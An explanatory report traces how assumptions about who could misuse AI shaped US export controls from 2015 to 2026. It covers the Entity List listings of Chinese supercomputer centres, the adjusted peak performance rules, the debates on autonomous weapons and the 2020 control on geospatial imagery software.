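# How assumptions about AI threats have shaped AI controls, 2015 to 2026

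## What a threat model is and how it enters a rule

Governments control artificial intelligence mostly by deciding who may buy, build or use certain chips, software and models. In the United States, many of these rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The danger officials had in mind has changed several times since 2015. They worried about supercomputers that could help a rival design nuclear weapons, then about weapons that find their targets by machine vision, about mass surveillance, and about chips that serve many military uses of AI. More recently they have worried about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

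Each worry rests on assumptions about who could do harm and what they would need to do it. Security engineers call these assumptions a threat model. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of something like a piece of data or a system. AI developers use the term in much the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses it to mean looking for plausible ways that a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and asking what access to the model would add to an attacker's existing tools.

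For a legal rule, a threat model has five parts:

- The actor: the person, company or state that would do the harm.
- The capability feared: what the AI system would let that actor do.
- The route: how the actor gets hold of the system and puts it to use, for instance by buying chips, stealing a model or opening an account.
- The harm itself.
- The input the actor cannot replace: something the actor needs, cannot make and cannot easily swap for something else.

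The last part is the most useful to lawmakers, because a government can seldom change an actor's intentions but can sometimes withhold a chip or a service. Withholding it works as long as the actor has no substitute.

Officials rarely write a threat model out in this form, so a reader has to put it together from a rule's stated reasons, definitions and exemptions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule on data centres that rent out computing power, is an example. The actor is any company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The capability is training or running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. The route is remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network without receiving them. The harms BIS lists range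 from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage and disinformation, and the input is a large volume of computing power. BIS exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because it said they do not pose the same threat, which suggests that its concern depends on what the chips are used for as well as who the customer is.

### How the control changes with the actor and the input

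Four simplified cases show how much depends on these assumptions.

| Feared actor | Capability feared | Input that is hard to replace | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maker of attack drones | Finding targets with a camera | Specialised guidance parts; labelled images of military targets | A licence for the part or the specialised software, and for military uses |
| A police force that tracks residents | Recognising faces across a city's cameras | A supplier willing to build and maintain the system | A list of barred buyers |
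| A state training a frontier model | Broad military and intelligence use | Very many advanced chips | A licence for chips above a set performance |
| A user of a hosted model | Help with a cyberattack or a weapon | An account | Duties on the company that runs the model |

A limit on the fastest chips would hardly slow the drone maker. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian military already runs small models on modest computer boards. The police force can get ordinary cameras and servers from many sellers, so a government can base a control on little except the identity of the buyer and its suppliers. A chip limit could do more to slow the state training a frontier model, because few companies can make the chips it needs.

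A hosted model runs on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud company, so the chips stay where they are. The user sends text and gets a reply, but never receives the model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. A government that fears this user has to work through the company, for example by requiring it to check its customers or to refuse certain requests.

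### Data, algorithms and compute

A rule that targets an input to AI has to specify which one. Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave policymakers an influential division into computing power, algorithms and data. Buchanan wrote that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year. Engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, wrote an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the weights), and ran it for days on high-performance computers. By Gupta and Reddie's account, Buchanan also argued that computing power, or "compute", gave the United States its most durable advantage, because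 the production of advanced chips is concentrated and a state can refuse to export them. He thought data was overrated as a choke point.

Training and running an AI model both use compute. Training sets the model's weights and happens once for each version. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses those weights to answer requests and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

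The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of operations in a whole training run, from FLOPS, or FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The FLOP count serves as a rough proxy for what the model may be able to do. US chip rules use a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP), which also accounts for the bit length of the numbers.

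A worked example gives a sense of scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would finish the training in about 290 days, and a hundred thousand in about 29. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 operations, which one chip can do in five seconds. Training a model of this size therefore requires a very large cluster, but almost anybody can use it once. A company that serves millions of users also needs a great many chips.

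### How a US export licence works

An export licence is permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. According to a BIS brochure for first-time exporters, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

The exporter first checks whether the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, cover the item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content (usually more than 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed countries) or are the direct product of certain American technology. Published software and information fall outside the rules.

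The next step is the control list, a catalogue of items with a code and a technical description for each. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read the codes. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as electronics (3) or computers (4). The letter gives one of five groups: equipment (A), production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) or technology (E). Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, so they count as electronic equipment. Each entry states one or more reasons for control, such as national security, nuclear nonproliferation or crime control. The exporter looks up those reasons on a chart of countries. If there is an X where the country and the reason meet, the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies.

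BIS illustrates the procedure with an invented example, a $10,000 item being shipped to Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. An exception for low-value shipments covers this item only up to $5,000, so the exporter has to look for another exception or apply for a licence.

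BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States, so an email can be an export. The definition also covers a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats the release as an export to the engineer's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains. The licensing rules also cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and an "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

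These terms are hard to apply to cloud computing. In January 2026 BIS did not treat providing cloud services as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the agency regulate remote access. Hosted models raise a similar difficulty. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it unsettled whether a provider exports anything when its model replies to a prompt from someone abroad.

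### Software and technology on the control lists

A customs officer can open a crate and read the label on a chip, but software and know-how require other tests. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) set out those tests in 2026, following the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common control lists.

Software needs a licence if a list describes it by its technical features, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and can include blueprints, formulae and models. Controls apply to it only if it is "required" to reach the controlled level of performance. Some states interpret "specially designed or modified" and "required" more strictly than others.

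The tests give uneven results for AI. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were controlled. Training data comes closer to passing because someone has selected and labelled it for a purpose, which is easier to show when arms makers prepare their own data sets, as many do. The tests are harder to apply to a general-purpose model bought off the shelf, which may end up in a weapon though nobody designed it for one. Brockmann thinks controlling all transfers of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The lists also generally exempt software in the public domain, which includes many AI models. Enforcement is also harder because a file leaves no trace at a port, so authorities depend on audits and digital forensics.

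A BIS rule once gave model weights their own code, 4E091, which classified them as technology rather than software. The agency never enforced the rule and removed the code in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The families of control

The simplest kind of control is a performance threshold on goods, which a manufacturer can check against a data sheet before anyone places an order. The US chip rules of October 2022 work this way. The threshold does not depend on the buyer's intentions, so a weather service and a weapons laboratory in the same country face the same requirement unless another provision treats them differently.

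A list of named buyers restricts exports according to who receives them. The best known is the Entity List. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes it as covering persons whom officials reasonably believe to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. A listing can restrict even ordinary goods that are not on the control list. Because the list identifies buyers by name, a buyer can evade it by using a front company or a new subsidiary. BIS also keeps a list of military end users and warns that it is incomplete, so exporters have to investigate unlisted customers themselves.

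End-use controls restrict exports based on how an item will be used. An exporter needs a licence for any item covered by the BIS rules, however harmless, if the exporter knows that it will help make chemical or biological weapons. This kind of control can cover goods that nobody thought to put on a control list. But it depends heavily on what the exporter knows, and usually the customer has the evidence of how the item will be used.

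BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a specific item, buyer or use now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. It takes effect without a public rule, so it is fast and hard for outsiders to see. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that chip companies received such letters in 2022, shortly before the October rule, and quotes a lawyer who complained that the items in these letters do not appear on the control list. In June 2026 Commerce used one to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its AI models Mythos and Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

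A training-compute threshold applies to the making of a model, and therefore to its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set one at 10^26 operations. The threshold only determines which models a duty covers; *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes its function as an "initial filter". Lawmakers decide what that duty requires.

Often the control is a duty to report information the company holds. Reporting gives officials knowledge they may use later, but it doesn't stop anyone from training or selling anything. It can also be a condition of an exemption. Under the November 2026 rule, American companies can receive advanced chips in five countries without the new licence if the exporter files reports.

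### Why officials choose one control over another

The obvious explanation for a control is that officials designed it to counter the threat they cite. If so, the control should restrict the input that the feared actor lacks, its exemptions should reflect differences in danger, and it should change when the threat does.

Another explanation is that officials regulate what they can count and inspect. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute became the target of US policy because chips can be counted and fit the existing routine of licences and shipments, while intent and use are hard to measure. They mean this as a criticism, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a similar point to justify the thresholds, describing them as an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

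An agency's legal powers may matter just as much. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and does not explicitly mention remote access. According to a statement published by the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreigners train models on American chips through the cloud. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 stays close to the three acts named in the statute. It requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent them to the companies in question, and it treats a later switch to such customers as a transfer. On this explanation, an agency starts from its legal powers and describes the threat in terms that fit them.

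Commercial interests are another possible explanation for changes in AI controls. Export controls cost chip makers and cloud companies sales, and a rule can also protect established firms from competitors. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped its worldwide plan for rationing AI chips in May 2025 amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. Gupta and Reddie see a deeper problem in Washington's failure to define the harm it wanted to prevent. Without that definition, they argue, officials could relax a control without showing that the threat had shrunk, and the debate could turn into bargaining over industrial advantage. Lobbying alone would be weak evidence for the commercial explanation, since companies object to well-founded rules too. Stronger evidence would be a control that changed when the commercial stakes changed, while officials' account of the danger stayed the same.

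## 2015 to 2016: supercomputers and nuclear weapons

On 18 February 2015 BIS added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had built two of the institutions' machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which ran on American chips. The US government believed that both machines helped China work on nuclear weapons.

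Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was then the fastest computer in the world. *Highlights* (2013), from TOP500, the project that ranks supercomputers twice a year, gives its speed as 33.86 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) on Linpack, a standard test in which a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Its 16,000 nodes, each roughly equivalent to a server, held a total of 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, which do the heaviest arithmetic. Its theoretical peak was 54.9 petaflops, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Builds World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2013), and the coprocessors supplied about 48 petaflops of that.

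BIS did not explain how such a machine helps a nuclear weapons program, but the link is probably simulation. China stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them in 1996. A state that no longer does so has to study its warheads largely by simulation, and a faster computer can simulate them in finer detail.

### The refusal of Intel's licence

In August 2014, before the listing, the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for supercomputing projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker, according to an Intel statement reported in CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied and the department refused, though Intel did not say when. The August notice looks like an is-informed letter, since it went to one company and concerned particular products and projects. The trade press did not report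 this until April 2015.

The refusal blocked NUDT's planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* reported a plan to double the machine during 2015, to a peak of 110 petaflops, with the same Intel chips. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, described the plan as a move to Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi. Either version required a very large order from Intel.

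BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), published as 80 FR 8524, gives the legal basis for the listing. BIS relied on § 744.11(b) of its regulations, the general test for a listing, which requires "specific and articulable facts" to support officials' belief about a buyer. In two sentences, BIS stated that NUDT had used American multicore chips, boards and coprocessors to produce the two machines, and that the US government believed the machines served "nuclear explosive activities" of the kind described in § 744.2(a). BIS published no evidence for that belief.

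BIS could have left exporters to apply Section 744.2, an end-use control, but Intel could plausibly have said that it knew nothing about weapons work in Guangzhou. The listing named the institutions and required a licence regardless of what Intel knew. The requirement covered every item under the BIS rules, with no exceptions. It applied whether a listed institution was the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, so Intel could not avoid it by selling through Inspur, which BIS had not listed.

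BIS promised to review applications for the four institutions case by case. In the same notice, it set a presumption of denial for seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that BIS linked to the Haqqani Network, a militant group. BIS may have wanted to keep the option of approving harmless sales to the four institutions. It is hard to see how that could have worked for processors, because a supercomputer's users share its chips and nobody can reserve one for harmless work such as weather forecasting.

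### How the United States measured a computer

BIS also had a performance threshold for computers, and it would not have stopped this sale. The measure was adjusted peak performance (APP), which BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains. For each processor in a computer, the exporter multiplies the number of 64-bit operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. This gives a rate R in teraflops, or 10^12 operations per second. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight W and adds up the results:

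APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight registers (small internal stores) that each hold 64 numbers or more. Supercomputers such as the Cray X1E and the NEC SX-8 used vector processors, and BIS based the weight for these processors on the share of peak speed they reached in practice on the applications it cared about. The formula that APP replaced in 2006 had overrated computers made of ordinary chips.

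APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suits a concern about weapons simulation, because physics simulations run in many small steps and rounding errors carry over from one step to the next. Researchers therefore usually want the 15 or 16 significant digits that 64 bits provide. Neural networks need much less precision, and a chip that did only 16-bit arithmetic for AI would have had an APP of zero, however fast it was.

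The limit in force in February 2015 was 8.0 WT. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) had raised it from 3.0 on 30 August 2014, on the grounds that ordinary multicore processors were improving quickly. This relaxed the general rule for computers, but in the same month Commerce tightened the rule for one Intel customer.

Tianhe-2 shows why it needed both. Each of its Xeon Phi chips had a peak of about 1.0 teraflops, Feldman reports. Their registers hold eight 64-bit numbers, far short of 64, so the lower weight applies:

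0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 WT

That is less than 4 percent of the limit. A whole node, at 54.9 petaflops divided by 16,000, comes to about 3.4 teraflops, or 1.0 WT. The complete machine is another matter. Under the 2006 guide, an exporter rated a cluster on an ordinary network such as Ethernet by its fastest node alone, but had to add up all the nodes if a purpose-built network connected them. NUDT had developed its own network for Tianhe-2, so the sum is

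0.3 × 54,900 = 16,470 WT,

about 2,000 times the limit. But nobody was exporting a complete Tianhe-2. Intel sold chips that were individually far below the threshold, and NUDT did the assembly in China.

In May 2015, three months after the listing, BIS narrowed the count further. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) dropped the requirement to add up the performance of nodes joined by purpose-built networks, so exporters combined only processors that share memory directly, without software in between. BIS said the change focused the control on "the more capable shared-memory computer systems", but Tianhe-2, the machine that worried it most, was a cluster of separate nodes. Its rating would probably have fallen from 16,470 WT to about 1. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit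 again, to 12.5 WT, in September 2016.

### A few buyers, one use and a machine too large to hide

A list of names was a sensible choice if officials were right that they could identify the buyers, see the machines and trace the chips. In 2015 only a handful of Chinese institutions could build or run a supercomputer like Tianhe-2. The machine filled a hall and topped a public ranking, as its builders wanted. It needed 80,000 Intel chips, and an order that large has an obvious destination even when it goes through a server maker. Fifty chips bought from a reseller would have been much harder to trace.

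The third assumption, that officials knew what the machine was for, is the weakest. China's national supercomputing centres also served universities, government departments and companies, and outsiders could not tell how much weapons laboratories used Tianhe-2. If the laboratories used it only a little, the listing mostly harmed other users, though heavy use may have justified that harm.

All of this mattered only if China had no substitute for American processors.

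### Chinese machines on Chinese processors

Sixteen months after the listing, a machine without any American processors took first place in the TOP500 (2016) ranking. Sunway TaihuLight, at the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, contained 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 chips (Merritt, 2016, *China Tops U.S. in Supercomputers*). NUDT took longer to replace the coprocessors in its own machine. HPCwire reported in *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017) that the upgrade was about a quarter complete in September 2017. The replacement was NUDT's Matrix-2000 chip, which had a peak of 2.46 teraflops, more than twice that of the old Xeon Phi. Strohmaier (2018) included the finished machine in a presentation of the ranking that June.

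| Machine | Main chips | Peak, petaflops | Measured on Linpack, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon Phi | 54.9 | 33.9 |
| Sunway TaihuLight (2016) | SW26010 | 125.4 | 93.0 |
| Tianhe-2A (2018) | Intel Xeon, Matrix-2000 | 95.0 | 61.4 |

The February 2015 ban is unlikely to have pushed China to make its own chips for TaihuLight, because the programme must have been well under way before then. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* reports that the organisation that built TaihuLight had already built BlueLight, a 796-teraflop machine on an earlier Chinese processor, in 2011. Sixteen months after the ban would also have been very little time to design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and get the machine running.

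The case of Tianhe-2A is less clear. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the ranking, said in HPCwire that NUDT had needed about two years after the embargo to design and build a replacement chip, Matrix-2000, and called the result impressive. But The Next Platform, a trade publication, had described the chip within months of the listing, based on a slide that NUDT showed at a conference in Frankfurt. The slide gave a speed of around 2.4 teraflops, almost exactly what the finished chip delivered. NUDT had also worked on similar chips for years. The ban most likely turned Matrix-2000 from a side project into the main plan.

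The ban probably delayed NUDT, which had planned to reach 110 petaflops in 2015 but was still installing a 95-petaflop system in late 2017. Large machines often run late, so some of the delay might have happened anyway, but two years is a reasonable rough estimate of how long the ban held up this one project. NUDT also remained dependent on Intel, because Tianhe-2A kept the old Xeons as its host processors. It used 35,584 of them, compared with 32,000 in Tianhe-2's nodes. The source of the extra 3,584 is unclear, though they may have been spares.

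None of this shows whether the ban slowed any work on nuclear weapons. Tianhe-2 kept running with the chips it had. From June 2016 China also had TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast on Linpack, though machines usually score higher on Linpack than on real programs. An interview with Dongarra published by SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference, gives speeds of 30 to 40 petaflops for some simulations on TaihuLight and about 1.5 for another that used a different mathematical method. The effect on a weapons designer would depend on the code and on which machines the designer could use, and neither is public.

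### The listings of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 BIS used the Entity List again, adding five more Chinese organisations. They were the supercomputer maker Sugon, the chip company Higon, two related firms in Chengdu and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019) quotes BIS as saying that Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT were leading China's development of exascale computers, which perform 10^18 operations per second. The law firm linked such machines to nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence. BIS had based its 2015 action on what it thought two existing computers did, but in 2019 it was acting against computers that China had not yet finished.

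The choice of names also suggests that BIS had changed its view of which input was critical. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* reported that one of China's three exascale projects relied on server processor technology licensed from the American firm AMD. Sugon's prototype used the same family of processors. By listing Sugon's chip affiliates, BIS could restrict American know-how as well as finished chips. The Jiangnan institute appears to be the Wuxi laboratory that CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* credits with TaihuLight's processors.

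In the same rule, BIS added four aliases that NUDT had used since 2015. BIS had skipped public consultation in 2015 partly because advance warning would have given the buyers time to set up aliases.

In April 2021, BIS added seven more names to the Entity List: the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip businesses, Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. Merritt had named the Shanghai centre as the designer of TaihuLight's chip five years earlier. As in 2019, BIS set a presumption of denial. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) cites support for China's armed forces, for their "destabilizing" modernisation and for programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but does not specify which of these applied to which buyer. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds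 Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons and national security systems". Her statement also mentions hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and do not appear in the rule.

That is a much wider threat than the one BIS described in 2015, and a list of named institutions is less suited to controlling it. If nearly every modern weapon depends on supercomputing, any Chinese institution with a large enough machine is a possible concern, and BIS has to find and name each one. It was also becoming harder to find out about the machines. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that China had already reached exascale on two systems without publicising them. A year later BIS began to require licences for items going into any sufficiently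 large supercomputer in China, whoever owned it.

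## 2015 to 2020: weapons guided by machine vision

In 2015, AI researchers were worried about weapons that would need only a few chips, far fewer than the 80,000 Intel chips needed by the supercomputer that BIS was cutting off. That July, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, released an open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter's example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years rather than decades.

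Their confidence owed a lot to progress in image recognition. A deep convolutional neural network passes small filters over a picture in successive layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as wheels or wings. The network learns these filters from labelled examples. In the ImageNet contest, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, the winner's error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to about 15 percent in 2012, when a deep network won for the first time. That network was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. By the end of 2015 the winning error rate was below 4 percent. A network that can tell a bus from a lorry can probably learn to tell a lorry from a missile launcher if it is trained on labelled pictures of them.

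Under the signatories' threat model, unlike the one behind the Tianhe-2 listing, governments had no scarce input to withhold through export controls. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and warlords. They called these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They therefore asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would restrict what armies may do, regardless of what they can buy.

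### Rules on use

The US military began using machine vision in earnest in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project team was to label footage, obtain algorithms that could detect and classify objects in it, and find the computing power to run them, first for the campaign against Islamic State. The software marked vehicles and people for analysts and did not fire weapons. In 2018, several thousand employees of Google, one of the contractors, signed a letter demanding that it leave the project. Google decided that June not to renew its contract, and other firms continued the work. Maven's critics worried about where the technology would lead, since software that detects vehicles for analysts can also be used to guide missiles.

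The Pentagon already had a rule for weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected do not need this review, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire. The deputy secretary can waive the review when a military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but kept the basic scheme.

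The directive is older than the open letter and was written mainly to prevent American weapons from malfunctioning or attacking the wrong target. A rule on use suits that threat model because the department that writes the rule also commissions the weapons, tests them and gives the orders. The department has no such control over a foreign army.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of government experts. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

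Support for a treaty has grown faster outside the expert group than within it. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 156 states in favour of a General Assembly text that urged members to finish the draft with a view to negotiations. Only 42 states had declared in the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The next step was the convention's Review Conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists for 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted the conference to open negotiations on a treaty. It could do little more than that, so at the end of 2026, twelve years after the talks began, there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

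Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine, where small models run on cheap drones.

### The 2018 Act and the fourteen categories

Congress gave BIS a permanent legal basis for its work in the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Section 1758 also gave the government a new duty to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. In *AI Export Controls*, a study of the Act in a Berkeley law journal, Cremean (2025) writes that the drafters kept the language broad with China in mind.

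The Act also requires officials to give the public notice and a chance to comment before they impose a control. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Controls on AI software are hard to justify by these criteria because researchers in many countries publish their methods, much of the code is free, and American companies depend on foreign customers and engineers. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would not work, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few.

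BIS began in November 2018 by asking, in a published notice, how it should identify emerging technologies. It listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. The category for artificial intelligence and machine learning had eleven examples, among them neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing, cloud services and AI chips. A separate category, advanced surveillance, included face and voice recognition. The term "computer vision" alone is broad enough to cover missile seekers, phones that unlock by face recognition and machines that sort tomatoes.

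Companies objected that a control on anything so broad would make them lose foreign customers to competitors in countries without one. University groups feared for open research, largely because of deemed exports, since American laboratories employ many foreign students and much of their ordinary work isn't published yet. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), by the Washington law firm Akin Gump, makes the more basic complaint that BIS had named technologies without describing any threat that existing controls failed to address. The firm thought this fed the speculation about sweeping restrictions.

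That criticism seems right, because a list of fields is not a threat model, and a company reading the list could not tell which of its products might matter.

### The January 2020 control on imagery software

The first resulting control was much narrower by comparison. On 6 January 2020, BIS began requiring a licence for one kind of program for analysing geospatial imagery (pictures tied to places on Earth, such as satellite photographs). Akin Gump called it the first dual-use control explicitly aimed at AI software.

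BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional network to analyse such imagery or point clouds, which are sets of measured points that make up a three-dimensional model of a surface. The software must also do all four of the following:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce positive samples (the object of interest) and negative samples (other things).
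2. It reduces the variation among the positive samples by normalising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on both kinds of sample to detect the object.
4. It then finds the object in new imagery by matching the "rotational pattern" of the samples with that of objects in the picture.

Two of the four criteria concern rotation, because satellite images are taken from straight above. A lorry photographed from the ground nearly always has its wheels at the bottom, but in a satellite image it can point in any direction. A simple network treats a lorry facing north and one facing east as different objects.

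Suppose an analyst marks 72 parked aircraft that face in random directions. If the network needs separate examples for every 10 degrees of heading, it has an average of two for each of the 36 headings, which is very few. If the program first turns every sample to face north, adjusts them to the same size and evens out the colours, the network has 72 examples of one heading. The program can then search a new image for that pattern at different angles. This could let an analyst with no training in machine learning build a detector for a rare object, such as a particular missile launcher, from a small number of pictures.

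BIS did not describe the danger, giving only the standard ground for this type of control, that the software may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies a restriction. Defense One's *US Government To Restrict Sale of AI for Satellite Image Analysis* (2020) connected the rule with the problem behind Maven, that the military collects more imagery than it can examine. On that reading, officials feared that a rival would use American software to solve the same problem. *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), from another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, identified China as the likely concern. Either way, the software is a tool for finding targets from above, hours or days before an attack, and so differs from the quadcopter in the open letter.

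### A worldwide licence and a one-year clock

Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada, though BIS promised to judge applications case by case and could have treated London and Beijing very differently. The only licence exception was for exports by or to the US government. Source code also fell under the deemed-export rule. Akin Gump points out that a foreign engineer on a work visa in the United States would need a licence to receive the code even if that engineer had written it.

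The control had a large gap, however, because it applied only to software. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, a notice to staff at the American research laboratory, explained that the rule did not cover the technology needed to develop, produce or use such software, or goods that benefit from it. An engineer could therefore explain the whole method to a foreign colleague, who could then use it to write a new program.

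The code BIS assigned, 0D521, belongs to a series it created in 2012 as a temporary category for items that seemed sensitive but were on no list. The 0 stands for miscellaneous items. According to Akin Gump, the 5 marks a control that only the United States applies, and the 21 matches the number of a similar catch-all category on the State Department's list of weapons. An item stays in the series for one year, which BIS can extend twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. If nothing further happens, the item becomes "EAR99", the label for goods that BIS regulates but does not list, most of which need no licence for most destinations.

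BIS could have used its new powers under Section 1758, but those call for public notice before a control takes effect. Akin Gump suspected that officials wanted this control to take effect immediately. The holding series allowed that, and BIS asked for comments afterwards, until 6 March.

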